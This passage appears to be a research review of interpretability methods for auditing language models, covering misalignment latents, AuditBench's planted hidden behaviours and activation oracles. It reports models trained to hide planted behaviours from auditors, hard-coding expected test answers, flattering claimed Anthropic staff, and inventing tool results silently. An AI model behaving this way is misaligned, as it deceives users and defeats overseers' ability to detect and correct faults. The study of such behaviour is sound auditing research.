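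The researchers called the latent "provocative". Its closest tokens included "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt", and steering with it produced aggressive answers, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. The researchers were surprised that two such different faults had so much in common. Nothing in the latent's name or examples relates to health, so a developer who didn't already know about the inaccurate health data would have had no reason to examine it.

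### What steering shows about cause

Steering provides stronger evidence than observing that a latent is active when a model misbehaves. If adding a latent to a well-behaved model makes it misbehave, the added activity caused the change. Random directions can also change a model's behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their results with the typical effects of random latents. Wang and colleagues limited their steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

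But steering adds the same vector at every token, possibly a larger one than the latent contributes in normal use. It shows that the latent can cause the fault, but the fault may have a different cause in the faulty model. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent produced many illegal recommendations but no increase in factual errors. The models trained on bad advice scored between 61% and 92% on the test for factual errors, so this latent alone didn't reproduce their wrong answers.

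Removing a fault by steering a latent also doesn't show that the latent drives the fault. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines 1,000 latents that became less active after training on bad advice. Raising the latent whose activity fell most, which seems to represent the model's usual assistant manner, reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. But lowering many of these latents in the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI interprets them as protecting against misalignment, and the toxic persona latent as actively driving it.

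One of the ten latents that best restored good behaviour was most active on sad news and expressions of remorse. Adding it may have pushed the models into a serious tone in which malicious answers are rare. It seems unlikely that the models had become malicious because this latent was not active enough, but a developer who judged causes only by whether steering removed the fault could easily conclude that.

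The provocative latent needs similar care, because a grader looking for malicious answers would probably mark violent rhetoric as misaligned even if the original model's bad answers were calm. Researchers could test whether the latent helps cause the faults by subtracting it from both faulty models. If each fault became much rarer and the models otherwise answered as before, the latent would probably be part of the cause in both. Researchers could also have people compare the steered answers with the original faulty ones to see whether they are bad in the same way.

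As with the image classifiers, a successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues repaired a model trained on insecure code without using the latents. Another 35 steps of training on secure code lowered its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%.

### Finding faults in datasets

Developers might also use latents to look for faults in a dataset, such as wrong labels or accidental cues. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents do this better than simpler tools. They started with the more general task of training probes, small classifiers that use a language model's activations to answer a question about the text.

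They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The questions included whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether a tweet was happy and whether an athlete played basketball. For each dataset, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and took the activation at the last token. They then trained five kinds of probe on these raw activations:

- Logistic regression works directly on the numbers in the activation.
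- PCA regression first compresses the activation to a few numbers that capture most of the variation.
- K-nearest neighbours gives a text the most common label among the texts with the most similar activations.
- XGBoost uses boosted decision trees, as the additive pneumonia model did.
- A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network.

The latent probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two labels. To imitate a developer with several tools, the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset on validation data and measured its AUC on test data, first choosing from five baselines alone and then from the baselines and latent probes together. With plenty of balanced data, a latent probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding latent probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them also didn't help when data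 were scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, latent probes did no better than the logistic regression baseline when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

A weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of latent probes. Some earlier work reported an advantage for latents after taking each latent's highest value over all the tokens, rather than using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, latent probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when the probes also used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once they gave the baselines a good way to combine information from all the tokens.

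Latents did reveal two faults in the data. One dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT, and a single latent separated them with an AUC of 0.82. The latent responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A detector trained on this dataset could do well without learning much about how ChatGPT writes, just as the horse classifier did by using the copyright tag.

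The other fault was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation conflicted with the label turned out to be ungrammatical. The team then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the language models may have marked too many sentences as ungrammatical.

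Logistic regression could also find both faults. When the team ran the ChatGPT probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The CoLA probe flagged many sentences with wrong labels. The latent's one advantage was that it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels the language models had rejected. The two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on those whose labels were right.

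The researchers had the benefit of hindsight in this comparison, because they found both faults through latents and only then checked whether a simple probe would reveal them. Someone who started with the probe might not have thought to look at punctuation. Testing this would require a controlled experiment with investigators who don't know the fault. Kantamneni and colleagues note two other advantages of latents. Many already have names available online, and they can separate cues that a single probe would blend together.

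Latents also helped explain why a probe for the phrase "living room" did badly when the researchers translated the texts into French. The most relevant latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", didn't respond to the French phrase at all. On its own, it had an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts and 0.64 on the French ones. The researchers had first suspected that the probe relied on irrelevant latents, such as one for scientific equipment, but keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by just 0.024, far less than it had fallen after translation.

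### Where two models differ

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in models' outputs, specifically kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word by a 768-number embedding from a separate model, plus the probability that each of the two compared models gave the word. The autoencoder learns 3,000 latents from these representations. As with Domino, the embedding could outweigh the two probabilities, so *BehaviorBox* scales the probabilities up until they make up 70% of the total magnitude.

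The method keeps a latent only if its strongest examples show a clear difference between the models, and a language model then describes it. On about 80 million words from books, websites, code and other sources, the larger Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models were better than the smaller ones at unusual text, such as archaic or phonetic spelling. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than the original at predicting words overall, yet 17 of the 26 differences favoured the chat version.

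Tjuatja and Neubig turned eight of the descriptions into predictions about what the 13B versions of Llama and OLMo would write unprompted. For example, they predicted that Llama would produce more tabs and OLMo more commas. In 500 texts from each model, six of the eight predictions held with statistical significance. This is a better test than rereading the strongest examples, because the texts were new. But a difference between two models, such as a preference for tabs, isn't necessarily a fault in either.

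### Latents that miss similar text

The examples that activate a latent most strongly don't show what it misses, as with the living-room latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this problem on a smaller Gemma model in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate the latent. The prompt didn't include the latent's name, so a bad name couldn't affect the result.

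Of 1,347 latents whose names scored highly on a standard automated test, all but 82 activated on more than half of the new passages. Of those 82, 23 activated on no more than a fifth. The researchers mixed the passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples and had people read them. The readers rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents rather than from badly written passages.

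One known cause is absorption. Training favours using as few latents as possible, so a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra when a more specific latent for algebra is active. A developer who monitored a latent called "harmful requests" might likewise miss a whole category of harmful requests.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These figures may be too favourable, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that were rarely active or needed more context than a short passage provides. This excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent autoencoders. The study didn't cover the even larger autoencoders for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.

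### Names that don't fit

Kim and colleagues looked at the names themselves. Three language models each described all 16,384 latents in their Gemma autoencoder, and three experts in interpretability judged the results in separate sessions of about two hours. Each expert gave a final diagnosis by hand to between 85 and 106 latents. A classifier then learned from those decisions and labelled the rest:

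| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The descriptions fit | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| The examples have no clear pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| The descriptions miss a pattern in spelling or form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| The descriptions miss the topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two latents split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these estimates, only about half of the latents had a fitting description. Most of the others had no coherent pattern, so a better language model could not have described them. Cases in the last row can be hard to notice. One latent responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own latent. Each description looked correct until an expert compared the two.

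The counts are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. The F1 score, averaged over the five categories, was between 0.37 and 0.41 for each expert's session and 0.62 for the three combined. The classifiers' labels were much less reliable than those the experts gave by hand. Incoherent latents came out as the main problem in all three sessions, but the results differed on which kind of pattern the descriptions missed. One expert tended to read the descriptions before the examples, and later reversed three judgements because the descriptions had been misleading.

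Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses ordinary text instead of named latents. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in text, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions sometimes include details that were never in the conversation. These are easy to catch by checking the conversation, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

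A wrong name for a latent can mislead developers about what to repair, though it doesn't invalidate a steering result, since steering changes the same direction whatever its name. GPT-5 described the strongest examples of OpenAI's "provocative" latent as long political arguments, but the latent's name came largely from its closest tokens and the answers the model gave when steered with it. A developer who saw only the examples might have named it "political argument" and started removing political text from the training data. Researchers could test which name fits better by measuring the latent on calm political essays and angry restaurant reviews.

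## AuditBench and the search for planted behaviours

The researchers who traced malicious answers to a single latent already knew that their model was misaligned. Finding an unknown fault is harder. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and tested which tools helped an agent identify them. The agent did best with tools for questioning the model from outside. Tools for reading the model's internal activity improved the agent's performance on some models and worsened it on others.

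### Fourteen behaviours and four kinds of training

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. Models with the behaviour called contextual optimism give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Other models "solve" impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. Others express scepticism about AI regulation when the user brings up specific legislation.

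The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations written to draw out the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had noticed the behaviour in PRISM-4, so the model learned the behaviour from descriptions of itself.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the team trained them to keep it secret. The lighter version used conversations from which a language model had removed the confessions. The stronger version, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training make 56 models.

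### Measuring a tool by its uplift

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test and give it instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours. A run succeeded if a separate language model judged one of the ten correct. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

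With ten guesses, an agent that always listed flattery would succeed on all four flattery models without investigating anything. A tool's worth is therefore its uplift, the rise in the agent's success over the same agent without the tool:

$$\mathrm{Uplift}(t)=P(\text{success}\mid \text{chat}+t)-P(\text{success}\mid \text{chat})$$

The agent without the tool also gets ten guesses, so comparing the two agents cancels out most of the luck, along with any credit for behaviours that are easy to find by chatting. With chat alone, the agent found one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, which left little for a tool to add.

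Three of the tools make the model write something other than a normal answer. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the answer and the model continues. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of its own. With text completion, it continues plain text outside any conversation. Each of the three also has an assisted version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Another tool provides summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program.

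The other five tools use the model's internal activity: sparse autoencoder latents, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual way to build one. Researchers copy the model under study, insert activations at reserved places in the copy's prompt next to a plain-language question, and fine-tune the copy to answer correctly.

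### Results by tool and by training

| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| None | 35.5% | 0 |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

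The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the lighter secrecy training, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. No tool raised the agent's success on this hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

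The internal tools helped mainly on document-trained models with lighter secrecy training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained models. Of the five tools, activation oracles and one kind of steering worked best, while latents and the logit lens helped little in any group.

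On one of the easier models, the agent discovered the scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with assisted prefilling or text completion. These figures may be slightly too high, because this was one of 12 models that the team used to choose the tools' settings.

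The outside tools may also owe some of their success to how the team planted the behaviours. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, and a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's faults may well write another when asked to continue a text. A model that became too agreeable by accident would not have been trained on 40,000 documents describing that fault. User sampling exposed contextual optimism because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, a detail from its training data.

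### Why informative tools didn't always help

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool by itself. In one test, a language model read the tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, and the team suggests three reasons.

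Agents didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. Tools could also distract agents from methods that worked. With Petri's summaries, agents found a model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on those.

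Even a relevant clue might not lead to the right hypothesis. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the model was hard-coding answers. A judge who knows the behaviour can easily see why that latent matters, just as people who know about a hospital tag can recognise it in a heatmap. More capable agents may need less help using such clues.

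### Checking that the planted fault is there

An investigator can also find a real fault and get no credit for it, as happened with planted slices in image data. A scan of 11,060 AuditBench transcripts showed that some models finished an answer and then also wrote the user's reply. This happened because an average of 11.2% of the examples in the data for the stronger secrecy training mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

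The opposite problem is a planted behaviour that hardly appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which use Qwen3 14B instead of Llama. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to triggering prompts and far more often than the original Qwen did. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did. This kind of screening would still make the agent's failures easier to interpret.

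### Whether narrow training makes faults easy to find

A more general objection is that planting a behaviour by training a finished model on a large amount of data about it may leave traces that a natural fault would not. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models that had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with up to seven training methods and adjusted the training until nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then probably come from the training method rather than the strength of the behaviour.

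One of the methods was meant to be more realistic. The team put examples of the quirk into the data that the model's developers had used in a late stage of its original training, then repeated that stage. They also trained 96 "students", fresh models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. An investigator that didn't know the quirk then read an activation oracle's answers and tried to name it:

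| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Examples mixed into the original training stage | 10.8% |
| Imitation, average of all students | 16.3% |
| Imitation of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitation of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitation of a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

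Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are harder to read because they never see the unnatural text that their teachers trained on, only the teachers' fairly ordinary answers. A success rate on one set of planted models is therefore weak evidence of how a tool would do on a fault that arose differently. The rankings of training methods also changed between quirks, tools and base models, so researchers can't simply correct for the problem. Diluting the training data with unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, quirks became harder for the oracle to find in two, easier in two and about as hard in four.

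These models have only about a billion parameters each, and a preference for Italian food is a poor stand-in for deception. The best results also generally relied on comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, as the search for the toxic persona latent did.

Crude training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the quirky models and found that some had lost much of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. The logit lens was better at revealing quirks in models that had stayed closer to the original, with a correlation of 0.76 between its performance and the model's score on a test of general knowledge. To limit the damage, they recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones:

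$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

At *q* = 1 the model keeps the full effect of the training, and at *q* = 0 it is the original model. The experimenter looks for a value in between that preserves both the planted behaviour and the model's general abilities.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Another way round the objection is to study faults that nobody planted. The difficulty is that nobody knows their causes, so there is no answer to score against. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, get around this by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Their method, CHIVE, works as follows:

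1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have a language model pick out unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new answers each time and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

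In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. The function multiplies a random fraction by a value called "max", rounds down and adds a value called "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two values "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the code.

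The team turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. A language model, the predictor, then read the conversation and the proposed edit and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary text. As in AuditBench, the team scored each tool by how much better the predictor did with it than without it.

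These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different predictors:

| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3 8B, or when the number of consultations changed. Some of these researchers had helped create activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, and they tried hard to get better results, including by having another model adjust the prompts and settings overnight.

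### What the descriptions left out

The predictors did take the tools into account. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder changed Opus 4.8's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit wouldn't matter. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

One case shows how a description can mislead. A user asked Gemma what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. The activation descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma's memory and predicted that changing the default would make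 no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why such tools do better on planted behaviours. If a model has a planted fixation on submarines, submarines may turn up in its activity during a conversation about something else, and an investigator can easily notice that they don't belong. In a natural case, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The investigator needs to know which part of the prompt produced which part of the answer, and the tools rarely reveal this. The connection was explicit in the descriptions for only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

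Two limits of the test favour the predictor without tools. Its claims concern causes that someone can remove by editing the prompt, so a careful reader may spot them. It also excludes steering, because changing the model's activity comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. In practice, a developer could run the edited prompt instead of predicting the result, so internal tools would be most valuable where editing the prompt can't reveal the cause, for example when a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test but never said so.

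Supporters of these tools also argue that their main use is to suggest hypotheses, whereas CHIVE's predictors are given one. The team examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The team described only the behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The sample is very small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, but the result suggests that investigators should ask a language model for ideas before examining activations.

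### Newer tests of activations described in words

Later work found that these tools can supply information that a model doesn't use when asked directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Qwen did better with almost every wording of the question when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the text alone, so an investigator with a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

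In another test, which is closer to debugging, Qwen had to look up a fact or check a status with a broken tool, and sometimes invented the result without admitting it. Some activation descriptions at those points contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest Qwen represented the records as fake. Scores on this test varied a lot between training runs, so the researchers didn't use it to compare versions of the method.

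In a third test, the task was to tell whether a misleading mark beside a multiple-choice option had caused a wrong answer. The researchers let the autoencoder read several layers and earlier parts of the text, and rewarded true statements at the end of training. These changes raised scores on most tests, but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, which would also explain the CHIVE result. Part of the problem may be that the autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activation. With longer training it kept getting better at this, but its descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer.

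Activation oracles depend heavily on their training examples. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles built the same way but trained on different data. The second had a higher AUC (0.950 against 0.808) on a test about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. It did worse on the other four tests, and its average AUC was lower (0.817 against 0.849). A developer who used only one of these oracles could miss faults that the other would detect.

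An oracle might also ignore the activations and answer from the words they came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) checks for this by giving an oracle activations from identical words preceded by different text. If the answers differ meaningfully, the oracle must be using something other than the words. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) separates two questions about activation descriptions: whether a reader who can't see the original text can make correct predictions from them, and whether the text supports each claim in them.

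In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss. Researchers could test this with cases like the invented licence records. They could collect many conversations in which a model either made up a result or reported a real one, choose those with similar transcripts, and ask the same investigator to tell them apart with and without the activation descriptions.
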